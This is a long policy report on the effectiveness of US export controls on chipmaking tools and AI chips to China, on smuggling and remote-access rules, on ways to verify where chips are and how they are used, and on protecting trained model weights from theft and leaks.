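In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a denser SMIC chip in a newer Huawei phone, though it was less dense than the 5 nm chips of the leading foreign manufacturers. The controls did not stop China from making advanced chips, but they made those chips expensive and scarce.

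Multiple patterning adds steps, and each step costs money and can ruin the wafer, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that are usable. Suppose a finished wafer costs $12,000 and holds 60 large chips. At a yield of 60 per cent the factory gets 36 good chips for $333 each, and at 20 per cent it gets 12 for $1,000 each. The extra steps also use machine time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's Russian-language report *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов* says that chips of the 5 to 7 nm generations cost several times as much to make without EUV.

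Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yields. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. BIS administers the controls, so it had an interest in a low estimate. But people inside China's lithography project also told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed progress for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips.

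Controls on chipmaking tools do more harm to users who need many chips. A missile or a radar needs few, and an army can easily pay $1,000 for each. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands, so low yields and high costs matter much more. The case for tool controls is therefore stronger against large-scale AI than against weapons in general.

### Chinese-made machines

China's best-known lithography company, SMEE, promised an immersion machine for years. According to an expert cited by The Insider, the best machine it produced in series was suited to 90 nm chips, a generation from the early 2000s, and reportedly worked so badly that Chinese factories kept buying from ASML.

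In July 2026, news reports said that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started making immersion machines after taking in teams from SMEE and another Chinese firm. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to chipmakers including SMIC. ASML's share price fell by about 8 per cent on the news.

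The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted only a month earlier that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the announcement as an embarrassment for that forecast. The forecast may prove wrong, but 25 machines by the end of 2027 is not yet commercial scale in a country that already runs more than 300 from ASML. The source who described the project to reporters said the machines needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's, and analysts at JP Morgan made a similar point. A factory needs a machine that prints quickly, lines up its layers and keeps working through thousands of wafers, and nobody outside the project has seen whether these machines can do that.

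### The Shenzhen prototype and ASML's former engineers

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

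Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and the same people said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' help. From 2019, China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recruiters favoured recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties holding them back. One recruit was given an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues in the laboratory, who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, moved to a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

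ASML could do little to prevent this. European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and carried on working in Beijing. An export rule that covers only machines is incomplete because the people who designed them can take their knowledge abroad, but the team still needed parts. It took components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk. The team failed to get mirrors like those from Zeiss, which is the main reason the prototype lags.

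In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made and three to five years from commercial use. The source has a power of 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while those in ASML's production machines have several hundred. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory could not run profitably at 15 watts.

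Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that the publicity about China's progress is partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He also recalls that China once announced a DUV machine that, as far as he knows, no factory ever used in mass production. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, told Reuters that Chinese EUV was certainly feasible and only the timing was in doubt, since China knows that the method works. ASML took eighteen years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. China will probably need fewer, but the forecasts of 2030 and the late 2030s both rest on very little public evidence.

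### Which gaps matter most

The congressional committee mostly blames differences between allies. The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies* reports that as Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions. The committee wants bans that cover all of China, because a ban on named companies leaves neighbouring companies free to buy. The Dutch government prefers to decide licences case by case and says controls work best when allies adopt them voluntarily.

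For the chips that China makes now, the older machines already in its factories seem to matter most. A ban on new sales would come late because China has already stockpiled machines. Restricting servicing could still have an effect, which is why the MATCH Act's sponsors targeted it. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but an earlier episode suggests some caution about that forecast. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, yet a year later TechInsights found one of the world's most advanced memory chips, made by YMTC, in an ordinary computer drive. However, memory chips of that kind depend less on lithography, and YMTC could still get help from other foreign suppliers.

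ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting immersion machines "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it from building its own, and that the bill would speed up that work. He is not a neutral judge, since a complete ban on servicing would cost ASML 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. The committee's narrower version of the bill focuses on components. It would have American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as the light sources in DUV machines, and press allies to control it.

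Controls on components will probably matter most over the next decade, because the Shenzhen project shows that China can hire the engineers but still cannot make the mirrors. Components are also harder to track than whole machines. A lens or laser part fits in a crate, passes through brokers and does not need the seller's engineers to install it. As recently as October 2025, Chinese auction sites were selling old ASML equipment to any bidder.

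## How well do controls on AI chips work?

Governments can also restrict finished AI chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia, but these are easier to smuggle than the machines used to make them. The closest precedent is the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of fast computers.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that controlling computer exports was fairly simple before the 1990s, when only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them. Japan, the other main producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States. Officials measured computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

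By then manufacturers were building fast computers out of cheap microprocessors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, explained why officials could not easily control these microprocessors. Factories made them in runs of 100,000 or more, and dealers outside the Western alliance also sold them. Tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase, and owners replaced faulty ones themselves. Buyers could also link them. The transputer, a British microprocessor, had built-in communication links, so a buyer with standard circuit boards and software could combine several hundred without much trouble.

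Controls are not feasible below a certain level of performance. Suppose anyone can buy a processor rated at 100 MTOPS, and linking 20 of them wastes half their combined power. Anyone can then build a 1,000-MTOPS computer, so requiring a licence for 800-MTOPS machines only delays buyers who apply for one. The level rises whenever processors become faster, cheaper or easier to link.

Linking processors wasted some computing power because they had to share work and exchange data. Intel built its parallel computers mostly from ordinary parts, but they also needed special message-routing chips and software that had taken Intel hundreds of person-years to develop. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the hardware was nearly useless without that software, so someone who smuggled only the processors had much less than a supercomputer.

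The US government kept raising its threshold anyway:

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others |
| February 2000 | 12,300, or 6,500 for military users | Same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same group |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Same group |

The last increase reportedly followed the release of Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium scored 6,500, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold.

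Some computers reached forbidden users while the rules were still strict. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, its nuclear weapons laboratory, where one of Goodman's Russian co-authors was head of computational mathematics. American officials also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and it went back to the United States in 1997. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998. In January 2002 American officials still had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers slow enough that they no longer needed a licence.

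The export controls on computers in the 1990s may not have protected much. Designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion depends on data from real tests, which few countries have. A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS, the measure of computing speed used in the controls, had become a poor basis for them. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls, but a law required him to keep them.

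### How the rules score an AI chip

BIS now scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each number (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The rate is doubled because this counts as two operations, which make up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the rate halves and the bit length doubles, so the score does not change.

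Since late 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Less powerful chips also need one if their performance per unit area is high enough. This second test stops designers from avoiding the rule by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones that each score under 4,800.

The 4,800 threshold also covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for video games, which scored about 5,300. Nvidia then sold a slightly slower version in China that scored about 4,700. Consumer hardware seems to be starting to overtake the threshold, as ordinary computers did in the 1990s, but gaming cards are poorly suited to training large models because they have less memory than AI chips and lack fast links to one another.

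### What the United States has let China buy

According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. Policy has both tightened and loosened since then.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips; BIS presumes refusal |
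| October 2023 | The data-exchange condition goes, and the rules reach Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resume, and Nvidia agrees to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government |
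| January 2026 | BIS replaces presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) cover the 2023 and 2024 changes. The H200 decision was the largest relaxation of the controls. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is nearly seven times that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China a few months earlier.

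BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) announced the January change. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the upper limits as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so it just qualifies.

A seller must show that exports to China will not delay American orders. According to Pillsbury, a US laboratory must test a sample from each batch, and the Chinese buyer must guard the chips and screen remote users. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users (Federal Register, 2026). If Americans had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, more than twice the 200,000 AI chips that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. Actual sales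 might be much lower, since each one needs a licence and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips.

Supporters of the H200 decision argued that a ban would push Chinese companies towards Huawei, and that sales would keep them dependent on American hardware and software. Critics replied that Chinese AI companies' biggest shortage was computing power. The disagreement is largely about how quickly Huawei can expand. BIS raised its limits on computers in the 1990s because they had become impossible to control, but nobody claimed that about the H200.

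### Smuggling through third countries

Smugglers mostly get AI chips into China through front companies. A company in a country such as Malaysia orders servers, states that it will use them itself, and sends them on to China. The paperwork for the first sale may look normal.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the total from news reports, resellers' advertisements and a few known cases. If the median is about right, the number of smuggled chips was comparable to Huawei's whole output for 2025.

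Court cases confirm that the trade is large. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations. Police also arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips, which would be about 10,000 chips at $30,000 each.

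Despite these numbers, the controls make it harder to build one large cluster for training, because smuggled chips cost more, come without normal support and arrive in irregular batches. But smuggled chips are good enough for running finished models or for smaller projects.

### Weaker chips in larger numbers

After the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China. It was as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept it within the rule's limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which became the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to cover chips like the H800 by dropping the data-exchange condition.

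Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower licensing threshold of 2,400. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, along with more servers, electricity and links between chips, which is a serious handicap for training. But the speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, so officials had to restrict the H20 separately in April 2025.

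Linking weaker machines is easier than it was in the 1990s. AI chips come with the hardware and software for connecting thousands of them, because customers normally use them that way. The control now works mostly by raising costs, since anyone using weaker chips has to pay for more of them and for the extra power.

### Chips designed in China

Huawei designs its own AI chips, and the machine-tool controls affect the factories and yields that its output in China depends on. But a Chinese designer can try to have chips made abroad. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer, after analysts found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research group, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million of these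 parts for Huawei. If so, Huawei got more parts through this deception than it could have made in China in several years.

### Renting chips abroad

The simplest way around the rules was to use chips outside China over a network. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

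Data centres in south-east Asia grew to serve this demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) reports that the US government tolerated the rentals. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November 2026 to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies.

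Rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, stay where the controlling government can find them, and their owner can cut off a customer. But while the rental lasts, the customer can train a model and copy the finished weights home.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the dangers BIS cited were faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a change in the military balance. The rule left the performance thresholds for chips unchanged and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced.

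Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies (National Law Review, 2026). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips in a group. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

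At roughly 16,000 TPP each, 12 million is 750 H100s. With the exact score of 15,832, 757 chips come to 11,984,824 and the 758th takes the total just over the line. Newer chips reach it much sooner:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
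| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Figures from the *Toaster* article show how low the licence threshold is. If 758 H100s ran all year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would do about 10^25 operations, so they would take about ten years to train a model at the 10^26 threshold that BIS once used for weights. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had nearly three times the computing power the rule now allows without a licence. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and use them to run finished models, but it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

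The rule also has deliberate gaps. It does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent them there. Data centres may exceed the threshold for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, so companies or small groups from most countries can rent as much as they like. Someone who needs fifty chips for a week would be far below the threshold anyway.

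### Duties on sellers and data centres

A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects it to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

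The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change, even if someone else imported the chips. Suppliers must warn buyers about this requirement. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", according to wording quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

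That threat is probably the strongest part of the rule. American officials cannot easily punish a Malaysian company, but they can refuse to let it buy the next generation of chips. The threat works only on operators that expect to keep buying from American companies.

The rule separately requires licences for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Officials judge each application by the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product, TPP and quantity. The first reports were due on 1 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement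 for the United Arab Emirates that other law firms' summaries leave out, with an exception for approved companies.

A third set of changes addresses the route that Huawei allegedly used through TSMC. BIS already told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips were for data centres unless they had evidence otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways factories can rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is in China, another restricted country or one of the five newly added countries. Holland & Knight expects the rule to disrupt designers in Israel, who cannot qualify for one of the two trusted categories.

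### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS has legal power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a data centre that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS's support for it gives critics reason to question whether BIS already has that authority.

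BIS can answer that it is regulating the chips. Its rules have long treated a change in the use or user of an exported item as a transfer that may need a licence. It also restricts the use of ordinary goods in nuclear and missile programmes. On this view, the Malaysian data centre needs permission to put American chips to a new use, and the rental is only evidence of that use. The argument seems fairly strong for chips shipped after the rule took effect, since buyers receive them with a warning.

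The legal basis for controlling existing rentals is weaker. WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift. BIS claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, because that year's rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS interprets this to include chips in any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and the *Toaster* article mocks BIS for announcing a three-year-old ban that nobody had noticed. Nvidia's 51 per cent condition looks like an attempt to stay within the limit BIS describes.

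A court may not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review, so a company challenging the rule would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers. Most companies also depend on BIS for other licences, so they may prefer to comply. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the rule afterwards.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out from data centres in south-east Asia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China, but nobody has proved this in court.

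The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left that August. The Justice Department has since taken over and is conducting a criminal investigation.

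The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put its parent company on a list. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. If the report is right, Nvidia's own list did not stop sales to a subsidiary with a different name.

The largest allegation is in Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, which describes reports that Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China. At about $31,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $7.5 billion, so nearly all of the imports she reportedly arranged would have had to end up in China. That would have left the data centres almost empty, which an inspector ought to notice.

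Megaspeed denies the smuggling claims. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a company statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia says it investigated the claims and "debunked" them. Neither company is a neutral source, and the US government has not published what its inspectors found.

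Singapore is conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* reports that Singapore has charged Li Ming, an associate of Alice Huang, with lying to the server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it would go. The charges do not name Megaspeed.

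Megaspeed may have kept all its chips in south-east Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, a practice the US government tolerated at the time. After two years of investigation, the public still cannot tell whether Megaspeed, a very large buyer, smuggled chips or legally rented them out.

### Checking where the chips are

Officials already visit data centres to count chips, but a visit shows only what was there that day and requires the host government's consent. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro with diverting servers to China, alleging that they had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors can guard against this by reading serial numbers from working chips, though that takes longer than counting servers.

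Measuring electricity use is a cheaper way to check whether chips are where they should be. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power consumption. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a company that imported 10,000 H100s should need more than 12 megawatts when they are busy. If it uses only two megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. This check would miss a company that replaced diverted chips with older ones. It would also work less well at small sites, since 758 H100s use only about one megawatt.

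A chip could also help to prove its own location. In a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described how this might work:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in or near southern Malaysia. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond the physical limit. He could try to extract the key and answer from a computer in Malaysia, or disconnect the chip, which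 would at least reveal that something was wrong.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location in a similar way, but customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers would not. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but this helps only with shipments they already suspect are at risk.

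### Checking who uses them

Officials can know that a chip is in Malaysia without knowing who is using it. They depend on data centre operators to identify their customers, and the November rule requires chip sellers to check the operators' work. Operators can usually see who pays and how many chips each customer uses. They find it harder to learn who is behind a newly registered company in a third country, and they earn money by accepting it as a customer.

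Cloud operators can also see very little of what their customers compute, because many customers encrypt their data and responsible operators do not read it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. A developer would later show its training records to an inspector, who would check that the records could have produced those fingerprints. This might reveal an unreported training run without exposing the model to every inspector. It would require chips with secure hardware, regular access to those chips, and agreement from countries that now have no reason to cooperate.

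| Method | What it shows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Which chips are present that day | In use |
| Customer checks by sellers and operators | Who claims to be buying or renting | In use; BIS expanded them in November |
| Monthly reports on five countries | Where chips for American-owned buyers went | In force since November |
| Comparing imports with power use | Whether the imported chips are running | Malaysia has announced disclosure |
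| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software; compulsory version proposed |
| Fingerprints of model weights | Whether a large training run took place | Research proposal |

The November rule relies on the checks that are easiest to cheat, because the technical ones are optional or unfinished. Even so, a company that wants thousands of connected chips has to involve suppliers, a power company and a landlord, any of whom might notice something wrong. The controls will probably work best against large training clusters, and much less well against buyers who need only a few hundred chips.

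## Can trained model weights be contained?

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train a model there and bring the weights home as a file. Officials can locate the chips later, but the file can be sent anywhere. Some companies keep their best models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models without getting the weights. Others publish their weights, which nobody can then withdraw.

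### What is in the file

Weights are the strengths of the connections inside a model. At each step, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing its input by a set of weights and adds up the results. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. After another simple operation, that number becomes an input to the next step. A single weight means almost nothing on its own. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights to improve the model's output.

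Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it, so someone who steals the trained weights avoids most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also benefits from the training data and the developer's methods without having to obtain them. Using the weights still requires knowing the model's architecture, but RAND notes that a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

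Hardly anyone inside a company needs to read the weights, because a server can answer users' questions without showing them the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that weights, unlike training methods, are a single digital object that a company can isolate.

### How long a copy takes

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Copying it takes about 6 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 26 days at 10 megabits a second. A more precise format with two bytes per weight would double these times, and a compressed one with half a byte per weight would halve them, usually with some loss of quality.

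A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. The file is so large that copying it out at 10 megabits a second would take almost four weeks, which gives security staff time to notice the unexplained flow of data.

The servers still have to answer customers, but text is tiny compared with weights. If one server sends its users a total of 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends 20,000 bytes a second. Sending the 2.8-terabyte file at that rate would take more than four years. A thousand such servers could send it in less than two days, so the company also has to monitor the total output of all its servers and check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

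Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The limits also have to work in every data centre that holds the weights, and a popular model runs in many, some of which belong to other companies.

### Security inside the laboratory

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 report. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, compromising a supplier, breaking into a building, and bribing or threatening staff. It also defines five classes of attacker and a security level to match each.

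| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
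| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but disagreed much more about what states could do. They also agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

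RAND gave reasons why its assessment might be too optimistic. Skilled attackers usually go unnoticed for years, and government specialists said the public never heard about most of the major state attacks they knew of. RAND also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government wanted the weights would find them much harder to protect.

Leading companies have since described their security, but mostly without claiming a RAND level. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed these mainly at capable non-state attackers and excluded some sophisticated insiders, so the standard seems slightly below RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February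 2025 recommends a RAND level, starting at level 2, for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, but a recommended level isn't evidence that the company has achieved it.

Governments have asked for roughly the same. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, expects developers who sign it to plan for attacks by insiders and non-state outsiders. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. No leading company seems to have published an outside audit that gives its RAND level. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but an auditor could certify a level without revealing much to attackers.

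### Leaks and break-ins

The best-known leak of weights happened before most of these measures existed. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely to contain. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is less than a twentieth of the size estimated above for Kimi K3.

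In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, the company's chief executive confirmed. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

In both cases, the developer had given the file to someone outside the company. No theft of a leading closed model from its developer's own servers has become public, but a state that stole one would want to keep the theft secret, so this is weak evidence that none has happened.

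The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had copied documents about Google's chips and data centres, not weights. Defences designed to keep out strangers would not stop an insider like him, who already has a password and a reason to be in the building.

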